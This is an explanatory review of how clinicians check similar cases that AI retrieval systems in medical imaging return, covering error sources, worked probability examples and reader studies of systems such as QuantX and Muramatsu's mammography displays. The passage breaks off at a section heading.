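# How clinicians check similar cases retrieved by AI in medical imaging, and when they miss errors

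## How similar cases are retrieved and where errors enter

Content-based image retrieval (CBIR) searches an archive for cases that look alike, using an image instead of words. In medical imaging, the archive holds past patients' scans, tissue slides or photographs, and the search starts from the query case, the image that a clinician is trying to diagnose. Suppose a radiologist is unsure of a chest CT that shows a fine net of scarring at the base of both lungs. The radiologist draws a box around the scarring, and three past scans appear beside the new one, each with its confirmed diagnosis. Two of those patients had usual interstitial pneumonia, a pattern of progressive scarring. The third had hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an immune reaction to something the patient breathed in. The scarring can look much the same in both, but treatment for hypersensitivity pneumonitis begins with finding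 and removing the trigger, so the radiologist has to decide how much weight to give the third scan.

Doctors looked for similar cases long before software offered them. *Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), a review of retrieval in radiology, describes how radiologists in doubt turn to textbooks, websites and colleagues, or search the hospital's image store by keyword. Keyword searches run on written reports, which often omit the visual details that matter. *Artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer-aided diagnosis, and radiomics* (Santos, Ferreira Júnior and colleagues, 2019) explains that computer-aided diagnosis generally gives a single response, such as benign or malignant, while content-based image retrieval (CBIR) gives a set of cases similar to the unknown one. Clinicians can compare a diagnosis with these cases, and the hope is that the comparison will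 expose a wrong one. But a few close look-alikes may instead make a mistaken diagnosis more convincing.

### From an image to a ranked list

Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, give an unusually full account of one system, a research prototype for chest CT from the Viennese company contextflow. The radiologist draws a rectangle on one slice of the scan. A convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns to pick out visual patterns, turns the patch of image inside the rectangle into an embedding: a list of numbers that gives the patch a position in an abstract space. The developers had already done the same for more than five billion patches from 6,542 archived scans. Similarity then becomes distance. If the query patch has the embedding q and an archived patch the embedding d, each with n numbers, the distance between them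 is the ordinary straight-line one:

distance(q, d) = √[(q₁ − d₁)² + (q₂ − d₂)² + … + (qₙ − dₙ)²]

The system ranks the archived cases by this distance, smallest first, and shows the top cases, called the query's neighbours, with whatever labels the archive holds. Computing billions of distances for every query would take too long, so the developers built an index that groups nearby patches, first coarsely and then finely. With this index, a search takes less than a second.

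The formula contains no medical knowledge, so which images count as close depends on how the network was trained to place them. For the contextflow prototype, experts labelled the training scans with 19 visible patterns, such as emphysema or honeycombing (clusters of small cysts in scarred lung), and training put patches with the same pattern near one another. In *Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval and Intelligent Interactive Visual Browser*, Sotomayor, Mendoza and colleagues (2021) instead trained part of their network on a diagnosis, COVID-19 or no COVID-19. They explain that this moves images with the same diagnosis closer together, so that they form clusters. Older systems relied on hand-designed measures of brightness, texture and shape, which often missed the concepts that doctors use. Learned embeddings have narrowed this mismatch, known as the semantic gap.

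QuantX, a breast MRI program that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in July 2017, uses a much simpler ranking. Innolitics' *QuantX* reproduces the agency's decision summary. The radiologist marks a point inside a lesion, and the program outlines the lesion from that point and computes more than thirty features, including its volume, its roundness and how fast contrast dye washes out of it. The program also combines several of these features into a QI score. The radiologist selects a feature or the score, and the program displays the 45 archived lesions with the closest values, with malignant ones in red and benign ones in green. Two lesions with the same QI score may look different, because different combinations of features can produce the same score.

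Spada and colleagues argue that similarity means different things for different tasks: a lesion's form matters for diagnosis, its change over time for judging treatment, and its location in an emergency. A single embedding blends all of these, and they say no existing system lets clinicians choose between them when searching. However, QuantX has offered a limited version of that choice since 2017, though only among measurements of a single lesion.

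### Neighbours and label-matched examples

A clinician who sees archived images next to a new one cannot tell from the images how the software chose them. In the design described so far, the system picks neighbours by distance and then looks up their diagnoses, so these may disagree with one another and with any diagnosis the AI has proposed. In other displays, a classifier first predicts a diagnosis, and the software then fetches archived images with that diagnosis, called label-matched examples.

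If an AI wrongly classifies a photograph of a harmless brown growth as melanoma, a display of label-matched examples will show melanomas, as it would for any image with that prediction. A search for neighbours might instead return one melanoma and two harmless growths. Clinicians can still learn from label-matched examples by noticing that the patient's growth does not resemble them. But the examples' labels match the prediction whether or not it is right, so a clinician who mistakes the examples for neighbours will wrongly treat their labels as evidence for the prediction.

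Some systems mix the designs. The contextflow prototype first estimated which three of its 19 patterns were most likely inside the radiologist's box, then searched for the nearest cases with each pattern. This design meant that cases in the same group always shared a pattern label and that the three groups always had different labels. Several diseases can produce the same pattern, so a shared label did not necessarily mean a shared disease. To help the radiologist get from pattern to disease, the prototype provided a list of possible diagnoses with links to Radiopaedia, an online reference work.

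When a network learns its embedding from diagnoses, as in the system of Sotomayor and colleagues, it may place a query in the cluster for the wrong diagnosis. The query's neighbours will then tend to share that mistaken diagnosis, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

### Where an error can enter

Errors can first enter when the radiologist draws a box around the area to search for. If the box encloses a patch of emphysema beside the scarring, the search will return good matches for the emphysema instead of the scarring. Tests that QuantX's maker submitted to the FDA give some idea of how much the selection matters. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation of cancers from other lesions scores 1. The QI score had an AUC of 0.75 when the program outlined the lesions without manual input, and 0.71 when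 it worked from points that the study's radiologists had chosen. Each figure has a standard error of 0.05, so chance could account for the gap, but according to the summary of these tests, the outline does depend on the starting point.

An embedding may also reflect features unrelated to disease. Scanners differ in sharpness and noise, and hospitals differ in slice thickness and use of contrast dye, so a search may retrieve scans from the same machine regardless of what those patients had. Similarly, a search on a lung nodule that touches the chest wall may retrieve other nodules that touch it, whether benign or malignant. Studies often cannot show the effect of scanner differences because most or all of their images come from one scanner or model. All 108 test scans that Röhrich and colleagues used came from a single scanner, and 429 of the 652 lesions in the QuantX archive came from one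 model, the Philips Achieva.

A search can also mislead clinicians when it works correctly, because different diseases sometimes look the same on a scan. The patient in the opening example may have hypersensitivity pneumonitis even though the nearest scans all show usual interstitial pneumonia. A better embedding might not help if the image doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes the two diseases, such as that the patient keeps pigeons.

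Errors can also enter when the archive has no cases of the patient's disease, because a system that ranks cases by similarity returns the closest ones even if they match poorly. QuantX shows the 45 closest lesions with no minimum similarity, so it fills the page even for a lesion unlike anything in the archive. The 108 test cases used by Röhrich and colleagues included one patient with Birt-Hogg-Dubé syndrome, a rare inherited disease that causes lung cysts. If an archive lacked that syndrome, a search with such a scan would return cases of other cystic diseases, and their labels would not indicate that the right disease was missing.

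The diagnoses stored in the archive may also be wrong. Spada and colleagues want retrieved cases to be backed by tissue, microbiology or genetic tests and by documented follow-up, and warn that without this evidence even the closest match can mislead. For example, if a pathologist graded a prostate biopsy one step too low, the system may later show that slide, with its low grade, beside a new tumour that is equally aggressive. Standards of proof vary even among careful archives. QuantX accepts a biopsy result or, for benign lesions that were not biopsied, a clean MRI at least 12 months later, but that scan might miss a slow-growing cancer. A wrong diagnostic label is harder for the clinician to notice than a badly placed box, which is visible on the screen.

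### Biases and reliance

A faulty retrieved case does harm only if the clinician misses the fault. Research on such failures uses several terms that overlap in practice. Anchoring means staying too close to the first diagnosis or number one has formed or been shown. For example, a radiologist might think of usual interstitial pneumonia at first glance and hardly move from it after seeing a retrieved case of hypersensitivity pneumonitis. Confirmation bias means looking harder for evidence that supports one's view and discounting evidence that does not. The same radiologist might carefully study two retrieved scans that agree with the first diagnosis and dismiss a third that disagrees as an oddity.

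Automation bias is following a machine's output when one's own evidence should have overruled it. For example, the radiologist might notice patches of trapped air, a common sign of hypersensitivity pneumonitis, but drop that diagnosis because most of the retrieved cases had the other disease. Anchoring could produce the same final report. An experimenter needs to know what the radiologist thought before seeing the retrieved cases to tell the two apart.

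Over-reliance and under-reliance describe results, regardless of how the clinician reasoned. Clinicians over-rely when they follow an AI that performs worse than they do, and under-rely when they don't follow one that performs better. A single case can't show which has occurred, because even the better performer is sometimes wrong. Both terms are easier to apply to AI advice, where the system states a diagnosis, grade or measurement, than to retrieval. When retrieved cases have conflicting diagnoses, there is no single recommendation to follow or reject, so a researcher must first define what following them would mean, for example adopting the most common diagnosis among them.

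### How a reader study works

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose the same cases with and without a tool. Researchers compare each answer with a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as true, for example from biopsy or expert consensus.

In the study behind QuantX's authorisation, nineteen radiologists read breast MRI from 111 patients, 54 of whom had cancer. The study used a sequential design, in which radiologists first rated each case's likelihood of cancer with conventional software, then rated it again with QuantX's score, measurements and similar cases. The average AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.76. Because the same person judges each case twice, researchers can count harmful changes, in which a radiologist moves away from the correct answer after seeing the similar cases or the advice. The average AUC does not show how many there were, because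 it can rise even when some correct readings turn wrong, provided that more wrong ones turn right. However, the second look at each image might improve readings even without a tool. The study also cannot isolate the effect of the similar cases, because radiologists saw them together with the score and measurements.

In the study by Röhrich and colleagues, no radiologist read the same scan twice. Eight radiologists each read 27 scans without retrieval and, about a year later, 27 different scans with it, while other readers covered the same scans in the opposite condition. This kept readers from remembering cases, but it also means the study cannot count how often retrieval changed a reader's answer for the worse. The year's gap also complicates the comparison, because the four residents each read between 110 and 485 more chest CTs in that time.

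Both studies left the retrieval to run as it normally would. Neither planted misleading neighbours to find out whether radiologists would catch them.

### Clinical use in 2026

Makers' and regulators' documents show that commercial CBIR systems for clinical radiology exist, although Spada and colleagues write that there are none and that the few prototypes remain in academic settings. *Development and Commercialization of "SYNAPSE Case Match" Content-based Image Retrieval System* (Oosawa, Hisanaga and colleagues, 2014) reports that Fujifilm began selling SYNAPSE Case Match, which searches for similar lung cancer cases on CT, in October 2012. In June 2021 contextflow announced a certificate under the EU's medical device rules that allowed it to sell SEARCH Lung CT. Röhrich and colleagues had tested the prototype of this product, and Spada and colleagues include that test in their table of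 clinical applications.

The contextflow product is still on the market under another name. beudamed's *contextflow SERACH Lung CT* [sic], an entry in an unofficial copy of the EU device register, describes the original as a CBIR application in risk class IIa, on sale in three countries. beudamed's *contextflow ADVANCE Chest CT* lists the successor as available in 17 countries, with image retrieval as one of several functions. At the end of November 2026, contextflow's *ADVANCE Chest CT CE Mark* still advertised retrieval of similar cases from a curated archive, but the company's July 2026 flyer does not mention it. The flyer promotes nodule tracking, measurement of lung disease, and a partner's tool that scores a nodule's similarity to known benign and malignant ones (contextflow, 2026).

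The US national device register lists QuantX as in commercial distribution (AccessGUDID, *QuantX*, 2020). The entry last changed in October 2023, so it is weak evidence about whether QuantX is still sold in 2026.

It is harder to establish what Fujifilm offers now. *セキュリティ関連情報* (2025), a Fujifilm security notice, gives 31 October 2025 as the end-of-life date for the case database SYNAPSE Case DB, with limited support until 2033, but does not mention Case Match. In 2025 Fujifilm was still calling its newer three-dimensional search for chest CT a prototype. The Synapse name does not show that a product retrieves similar cases. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record lists Synapse Lung Nodule AI, cleared on 27 May 2026, as computer-aided detection.

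Retrieval software is on sale, but the sources cited here don't show how often anyone opens the similar cases it finds. contextflow reports that Leiden University Medical Center built SEARCH Lung CT into its image store. On the company's product page, a radiologist in Innsbruck describes using contextflow every day for interstitial lung disease, but values it for measuring how far the disease has progressed.

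Spada and colleagues are probably right that adoption is limited. They cite a 2024 survey in which 48% of European radiologists reported using AI, but mostly for detection, classification and reporting. They also say that search tools for tissue slides in pathology are feasible but not widely used for diagnosis. They attribute the limited adoption to a shortage of archives with verified diagnoses, the lack of agreed measures of retrieval quality, and regulations written for software that gives a yes-or-no answer. The FDA did authorize QuantX, by creating a new device category with its own conditions. Makers must show that the software improves radiologists' performance and warn of situations in which it may fail, but they do not have to report how often radiologists changed a correct reading to a wrong one after using the software.

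## What retrieved cases can reveal about a wrong diagnosis

A retrieved case with a confirmed diagnosis is evidence about the new patient, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose the patient has either disease A or disease B, which are equally likely before the search, and each retrieved case has an 80% chance of sharing the patient's disease. A radiologist suspects A, but four of the five retrieved cases had B and one had A.

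If the patient has B, each neighbour has an 80% chance of having B too. If the patient has A, that chance is 20%. Each neighbour with B therefore multiplies the odds for B by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and the neighbour with A divides them by 4. If the neighbours are independent of one another, the result is:

odds for B = 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4³ = 64 to 1

That is a probability of 98.5%. Even if the radiologist had good grounds for A and started at 10 to 1 in its favour, the odds after seeing the neighbours would be 6.4 to 1 for B. On these assumptions, similar cases are a powerful check on a wrong diagnosis, but much of that power comes from assuming independence.

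### When five neighbours count as one

Suppose the patient has a lung nodule that touches the chest wall, and the system returned all five neighbours because their nodules touch it too. Their labels then reflect one fact about the image and together count for about as much as a single neighbour with B. The odds for B fall to 4 to 1, or 80%, and the radiologist who started at 10 to 1 for A should now stay with A, at 2.5 to 1. If contact with the chest wall has no bearing on the choice between A and B, even 4 to 1 is too high. The radiologist can't tell from the labels which version of the example applies, because every version shows four Bs and one A.

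Something like this happens with tissue slides. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a signature in the image. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models, networks that developers train once on large collections of slides and then reuse for many tasks. The test set had 2,000 small patches of tissue from five types of cancer and five medical centres. For every patch, the researchers took the 50 nearest neighbours and calculated a ratio over the whole set:

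robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, so its neighbours shared a medical centre more often than a cancer type.

The researchers then classified each breast and colon cancer patch by the most common cancer type among its neighbours and examined the mistakes. Both cancers had samples from all five centres, so if the centre had no effect, 20% of the neighbours that led to a wrong prediction would come from the patch's own centre. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did. A pathologist using such a search could see several cases of the same wrong cancer, retrieved mainly because they came from the same centre as the sample being diagnosed. Pathologists would catch many of these particular mistakes, though, because the test used cancers of different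 organs and they usually know which organ a sample came from.

Newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later test by Kömen and colleagues of 20 models, none of which was fully robust. Correcting both the stain colours and the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports that information about the hospital can affect predictions for whole slides, although some models resisted this well on one dataset. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Extra training raised the robustness index of every model tested, towards about 0.9, but on one of the datasets neighbours shared a diagnosis slightly less often afterwards.

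### Wrong labels and rare diseases

The example also assumes that every label in the archive is correct. If 10% are wrong, a neighbour's label can match the patient's disease in two ways. The neighbour may have the same disease and the right label (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or the other disease and the wrong label (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). The chance of a match falls from 0.80 to 0.74, and each label multiplies the odds by 0.74 ÷ 0.26, or about 2.8, instead of 4.

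| Wrong labels in the archive | Chance that a neighbour's label matches the patient's disease | Odds for B if the five neighbours are independent | Odds for B if they count as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 64 to 1 (98.5%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| 10% | 0.74 | 23 to 1 (96%) | 2.8 to 1 (74%) |
| 25% | 0.65 | 6.4 to 1 (86%) | 1.9 to 1 (65%) |

The last row is plausible for large public datasets. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists judged whether a named finding was present on chest radiographs. The dataset's label matched one radiologist's answer on 74.4% of 480 films and the other's on 66% of 150 different films. Some of the mismatch reflects how hard the films are to read, because the two radiologists agreed on only 74% of the films they both judged. Labels should be more accurate in archives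 with biopsy results.

The wrong labels in the table are spread evenly across the archive, which is probably optimistic. Doctors are most likely to mislabel a case of A as B when it looks like B, and a search using another case of A that looks like B will find those mislabeled cases.

The results also depend on how common each disease is in the archive. Baldi, Murace and colleagues (2009), in *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system*, tested an early system that compared close-up photographs of skin growths by colour and texture. When the query was a benign mole, 95.2% of the top five results were also benign moles. But benign moles made up 85.8% of the archive, so picking photographs at random would have done almost as well. When the query was a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that made up only 0.21% of this archive, 40% of the top five were basal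 cell carcinomas. That is about 190 times the rate expected by chance, but most of the results had a different diagnosis.

These figures allow a rough version of the earlier calculation. If all the mismatched results for carcinomas were benign moles, a benign neighbour would turn up 95.2% of the time for a benign mole and 60% of the time for a carcinoma, so it would multiply the odds for a benign mole by only 1.6. A carcinoma neighbour would turn up 40% of the time for a carcinoma and at most 4.8% of the time for a benign mole, so it would multiply the odds for carcinoma by at least 8. In an archive like this, several benign neighbours should offer a clinician little reassurance, but even one malignant neighbour deserves close attention.

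### Neighbours that share the AI's mistake

Many systems show similar cases next to the AI's diagnosis, and clinicians want to know whether those cases support it. When a system selects only cases labeled with the predicted diagnosis, the labels match it whether it is right or wrong. The probability of a match is 1 either way, so each label multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is correct by 1 ÷ 1 = 1. Even five matching labels don't change those odds.

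The only possible warning of a wrong diagnosis is a visible mismatch between the retrieved cases and the patient's image, and how visible it is depends on how the software picks the cases. If the AI predicts melanoma and the software picks typical melanomas, a harmless growth may look out of place beside them, but so may a real melanoma with an unusual appearance. If the software picks the melanomas most similar to the patient's image, a mismatch will be harder to see. Clinicians can't easily check which kind of case they are seeing because, as *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out, a person can't readily confirm that a case is the nearest one without access to the whole set. Researchers have tested whether clinicians notice a mismatch by pairing retrieved cases with wrong advice.

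The labels of true neighbours carry information, but less when the neighbours come from the same embedding as the AI's diagnosis. The simple classifier that de Jong and colleagues used is the extreme case. It predicts the most common label among the nearest neighbours, so no other label can outnumber the predicted one when those neighbours are displayed. Most classifiers learn a boundary that divides the embedding into regions, one for each disease. If the network places a case of A just inside B's region, its neighbours will probably be a mixture of A and B, which is a useful warning. If the network places it deep among the cases of B, the AI will be confident in its wrong diagnosis and nearly all the neighbours will have the same label.

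Such neighbours can still help a clinician work out why the AI went wrong. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) examined language models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. The training examples nearest to a misclassified sentence pair often revealed a misleading pattern the model had learned or a wrong label in the training data. In imaging, a radiologist might notice that all five neighbours of a scan the AI wrongly labelled as pneumothorax (air around the lung) show a chest tube, which is used to treat the condition, and realise that the AI may have responded to the tube. To notice this, the radiologist has to compare the images themselves, not just their labels.

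A separate retrieval model, with its own embedding, could provide a more independent check. If the patient has A and the AI wrongly predicts B, the second model might still retrieve mostly cases of A. If its mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, and each of the five cases it retrieved had an independent 80% chance of being A, most of the five would be A 94% of the time. If the five were always either all A or all not A, the figure would be 80%.

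A second model would show the clinician mostly different cases. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared 18 public models on 2,500 chest radiographs and found that two models shared, on average, fewer than one of a film's ten nearest neighbours. But the models could still make related mistakes. A simple classifier identified the scanner's manufacturer from a model's embedding for 85.7% of films, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common manufacturer. Two models could therefore return different films and still both favour films from the same make of scanner. The researchers did not test whether disagreement between models helps to flag unusual films. Neighbours from another kind of data, such as a tissue slide alongside a CT scan, might make the mistakes less related, because a scanner's quirks cannot affect both.

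### Looking alike and having the same disease

In the worked example, 80% is how often a similar-looking case has the same disease, but many retrieval studies measure only how similar the cases look. Choe, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, built a system that compared chest CT scans by their emphysema, airway walls and small blood vessels. It returned five scans for each of 50 query scans, and two radiologists rated how similar they looked. Of these ratings, 64.8% were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, meaning that at least two features were similar. One radiologist gave these ratings to 53.2% of the scans and the other to 76.4%. Their agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

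Every patient in that archive had obstructive lung disease, so the ratings cannot show whether the system would tell one disease from another. A second, stricter test checked whether the system could find each query patient's own earlier scan in the archive. These scans were taken about three years before, and a radiologist had confirmed that the lungs looked much the same. The system ranked the earlier scan first for only 20 of the 50 patients, and in the top five for about two thirds.

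People may disagree about how similar two images are because they are looking at different parts of them. For *Image Similarity Ranking of Focal Computed Tomography Liver Lesions* (2016), Faruque, Antani and colleagues asked ten volunteers, two of them with medical training, to rank pairs of liver images by similarity. The median agreement between two volunteers was 0.37 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. It rose to 0.58 for images in which the volunteers had outlined the same area as the lesion.

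Newer models' similarity rankings do not necessarily match doctors' judgments. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues showed a radiologist 300 sets of three chest radiographs and asked which of two films was clinically more similar to the third. None of the 18 models matched the radiologist's choices more often than chance. A second radiologist judged 100 of the sets and agreed with the first on 73. However, the researchers drew the films at random, so in many sets neither film was a close match. A model could do badly on these comparisons and still find similar cases in a large archive.

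How often retrieved cases show the right condition varies with the difficulty of the task. In *Self-Supervised Text-Vision Alignment for Automated Brain MRI Abnormality Detection*, 93% of the top 15 results were correct in searches for cavities left by surgery, compared with 76% for metastases and 72% for Alzheimer's disease. The wrong results often showed conditions that looked similar or were ambiguous. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) covers a rare and difficult group of tumours. Depending on the model, the first result had the correct diagnosis in 50 to 63% of cases, and the top five included it in 73 to 81%. In the other 19 to 27% of cases, a pathologist would not have found the correct diagnosis in any of the five. All the slides came from one institution and the same scanners, so these figures may not hold elsewhere.

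In *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports*, Shmueli, Bressem and Hope (2026) compared how often search results matched the body part in a query image and how often they matched its diagnosis. A radiologist on the team checked the top five results for each of 17 CT images of the heart or blood vessels. At least one result showed the right body part for all 17 images, but at least one matched the diagnosis for only 12. The sample is small, and each query included a short text naming the finding, so a search with the image alone would probably have done worse.

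A search that mixes up two similar diseases can still score well if most cases in the archive are easy to tell apart from the query case. *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) therefore includes a test on groups of conditions that look alike in the same part of the body, such as an enlarged pulmonary artery and swollen lymph nodes beside it. Its system also lets the user choose which finding or disease the search focuses on, an option that Spada and colleagues had found missing from existing systems a month earlier.

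### What a clinician needs to catch an error

Even when the retrieved cases are good matches, a clinician can catch a wrong diagnosis from the images only if they show a visible difference. In the opening example, the patient's scan might show patches of trapped air that are absent from the retrieved scans of usual interstitial pneumonia. If it shows no trapped air, comparing the images may not separate the two diseases. Baldi and colleagues argued that look-alikes with a different diagnosis are worth showing for this reason, especially when a growth is borderline. A clinician who sees only melanomas learns what melanoma can look like, but not how a harmless growth that resembles it would differ.

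The clinician must also know which differences matter. An inexperienced radiologist might notice the trapped air but attribute it to how the patient was breathing. The same radiologist might reject a correct diagnosis because the retrieved scans look smoother, when thicker slices are the only reason. The labels beside the images give each retrieved case's diagnosis but not the features that led to it.

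Finally, the clinician needs a reason to look closely. A radiologist who suspects usual interstitial pneumonia has little reason to search for trapped air if the AI and all five neighbours give the same diagnosis, even if that diagnosis is wrong. A neighbour with a different diagnosis provides a reason, but such neighbours also appear often when the radiologist is right. If each of five independent neighbours has an 80% chance of sharing the patient's disease, all five will share it only 33% of the time. A radiologist with the correct diagnosis would therefore see at least one neighbour with a different diagnosis in about two thirds of cases, and might learn to ignore such neighbours.

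## Studies of similar images shown without an AI diagnosis

In the QuantX study, radiologists saw similar cases together with a score. Medical physicist Chisako Muramatsu and colleagues ran several studies of mammograms (breast X-rays) in which readers saw similar images and their diagnoses but got no AI advice.

### Four benign and four malignant images

*Usefulness of presentation of similar images in the diagnosis of breast masses* (Muramatsu, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure most fully. The reader first saw a small square cut from a mammogram, containing one mass, and rated the mass on a sliding scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 1 (definitely malignant). Four benign masses then appeared on one side of the image and four malignant ones on the other, and the reader rated the original mass again. The reader could press a button to see four more of each.

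To choose these images, the software first discarded archived masses that differed too much in size from the patient's. It ranked the rest with a small neural network that used measurements of each mass's shape, contrast and margin (its edge) to predict how similar two masses would look to a radiologist. The researchers had trained this network on 300 pairs of masses that radiologists had rated for similarity.

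Because the display always held four benign and four malignant masses, a reader could learn nothing by counting labels. In the earlier calculation, the labels would multiply the odds of cancer by 1. The evidence came from comparing how closely each side resembled the patient's mass. For a typical cancer, the malignant images should match well and the benign ones poorly. The researchers called the displayed images "reference images" because sometimes nothing on one side was very similar to the patient's mass.

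### When the images confirm a first mistake

*Investigation of Similarity Measures for Selection of Similar Images in Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Muramatsu, 2008) describes an early observer study in which eleven radiologists rated 60 masses, half of them malignant. Their AUC was about the same with similar images as without. The team's 2010 analysis of its initial observer study found the same result. The two may describe some of the same readings, so they are best counted as one piece of evidence.

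Even so, the radiologists in the 2008 study changed their ratings towards the correct answer more often than away from it. Such changes may not affect the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen benign mass, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. If a reader has rated every benign mass below 0.7, raising a cancer's rating from 0.7 to 0.85 leaves the AUC the same.

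The 2010 analysis also found that similar images did not help with cancers that look benign or benign masses that look malignant. Muramatsu and colleagues explained two years later that a radiologist's first assessment of such a mass is likely to be wrong, and that the similar images only reinforce it.

Suppose a radiologist sees a cancer that happens to be smooth and round, and rates the mass 0.2 because of its smooth margin. The software also ranks images by visible features, so it finds four smooth benign masses that match closely, while most of the available cancers are ragged and match poorly. After comparing the mass with both groups, the radiologist lowers the rating to 0.1. The comparison was accurate, because the mass does look more like the benign ones.

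The mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a mass is initially as likely to be benign as cancerous, and a smooth margin is four times as common in benign masses as in cancers. After the radiologist accounts for the smooth margin, the odds that the mass is benign are 4 to 1, or 80%. The close match with the benign images comes from the same smooth margin, so it should not change the odds. A radiologist who treats the match as new evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%.

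Muramatsu's software was probably more prone to this than most, because the researchers had trained it to match radiologists' judgments of which masses look alike. That makes the images more convincing, but the software will also tend to retrieve misleading images for masses that mislead radiologists. A stated probability can do the same harm. The researchers note that if a radiologist suspects cancer in a benign mass that looks malignant, and the computer also gives a high probability of cancer, the radiologist will become more confident in the wrong answer.

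In the first study, the team also found that textbook examples in the archive made radiologists comfortable and helped them respond sensibly, whereas atypical ones could make them anxious, especially if they were cancers. The team decided to try again using an archive with fewer confusing cases.

### The second study

The researchers had tried to exclude atypical masses from the first study's archive using a computer's estimate of how likely each mass was to be malignant, but the estimate wasn't accurate enough. This time Muramatsu graded every available mass by eye, from 1 (difficult to classify) to 4 (easy), with 0 for unclear masses and poor images. Only masses graded 3 or 4 were eligible for the archive, which contained 429 cancers and 480 benign masses. The 100 test masses, half of them malignant, had grades of 2 to 4.

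Ten readers took part in Chicago and eleven in Nagoya. With the similar images, the average AUC rose from 0.915 to 0.924 in the US group and from 0.913 to 0.925 in the Japanese group. The 50 cancers and 50 benign masses form 2,500 cancer-benign pairs, so the average US reader ranked roughly 22 more pairs correctly and the average Japanese reader roughly 30 more. The US gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the Japanese gain was not significant (p = 0.13). Results varied more among the Japanese readers. One improved from 0.905 to 0.958, while the reader with the best unaided score fell from 0.969 to 0.941.

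The researchers also counted every change of more than 0.1 in a rating. The average US reader made 13 such changes towards the correct diagnosis and 8 away from it, and the average Japanese reader made 16 and 7. So most ratings changed by 0.1 or less, and about a third of the larger changes were in the wrong direction. These counts don't measure how often a diagnosis changed. A reader who goes from 0.05 to 0.20 on a benign mass is counted as making a harmful change but would probably still leave the mass alone, while a move from 0.46 to 0.54 isn't counted even if it would lead to a biopsy.

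Less experienced readers seem to have gained the most. *Presentation of similar images for diagnosis of breast masses on mammograms* (Muramatsu, Schmidt and colleagues, 2009) analysed results from five residents, whose average AUC rose from 0.880 to 0.896 (p = 0.040). These averages are identical to those of five of the ten US readers in the 2012 paper, so the analysis almost certainly reuses data from the second study and does not separately confirm it. The other five US readers, who were breast specialists or training to be, had little room to improve on such easy cases, and their average went from 0.950 to 0.953.

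The 2009 analysis highlights four cancers that the residents at first rated fairly low. After seeing the similar images, they raised their ratings almost to the breast radiologists' level. Unlike the cancers in the first study, these probably showed signs of malignancy that a specialist would recognise but a resident had overlooked or underrated. Similar images can correct a reader who has misjudged what is visible, but they are much less likely to help when the visible signs are misleading.

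No reader took a second look without similar images or with randomly chosen ones, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice, as in the QuantX study.

### Why US readers grew suspicious of benign masses

The two groups reacted differently to benign masses. Japanese readers had mostly rated them low at first, and the similar images made them more confident. Several US readers raised their ratings, including some who had first thought a mass was benign. Most of the US group's harmful changes were on benign masses. In one example, the first ratings ranged from uncertain to probably benign. After seeing the similar images, some US readers became more suspicious, while most of the Japanese readers kept their first ratings.

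The layout may have contributed to this. Every benign mass appeared next to four proven cancers, selected as the ones that most resembled it. A reader mainly worried about missing a cancer may take any resemblance to these cancers as a warning, even when the benign images match the mass better.

Muramatsu and colleagues suggest that US radiologists have more reason than Japanese radiologists to worry about malpractice claims. They cite an insurers' study in which breast cancer was the most frequent subject of such claims, and 41% of claims led to payments, which averaged about $438,000. In surveys, about half of US radiologists said a patient had filed a claim against them. The researchers found no figure for radiology in Japan, where courts saw about 1,000 medical lawsuits a year and four other specialties accounted for more than 60% of them. They present defensive medicine as a conjecture,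 and the US and Japanese figures are only loosely comparable.

Reading habits also differed. US readers relied mainly on the margin of a mass, while Japanese readers also considered its density. Japanese women tend to have dense breasts, which can hide the margin. Several Japanese readers complained that they couldn't judge density properly from a small square image without the rest of the breast. Reporting categories could matter too. In the US, "probably benign" means a risk of cancer below 2%, while the corresponding Japanese category covers risks of about 2 to 10%, so US radiologists stop using the category at a lower level of suspicion.

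A simpler explanation may be that the two groups differed in experience. Half of the US readers were residents, while ten of the eleven Japanese readers had certificates in breast imaging and an average of 13 years' experience. The researchers were unsure how much this explained. The experienced US radiologists tended to change their ratings only slightly, which suggests that much of the US group's change, in both directions, came from the residents.

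The AUC would not reflect a general rise in suspicion. If a reader added 0.1 to every rating, the order of the masses and the AUC would stay the same, but more benign masses would cross the reader's threshold for recommending a biopsy.

### What a cleaned archive leaves out

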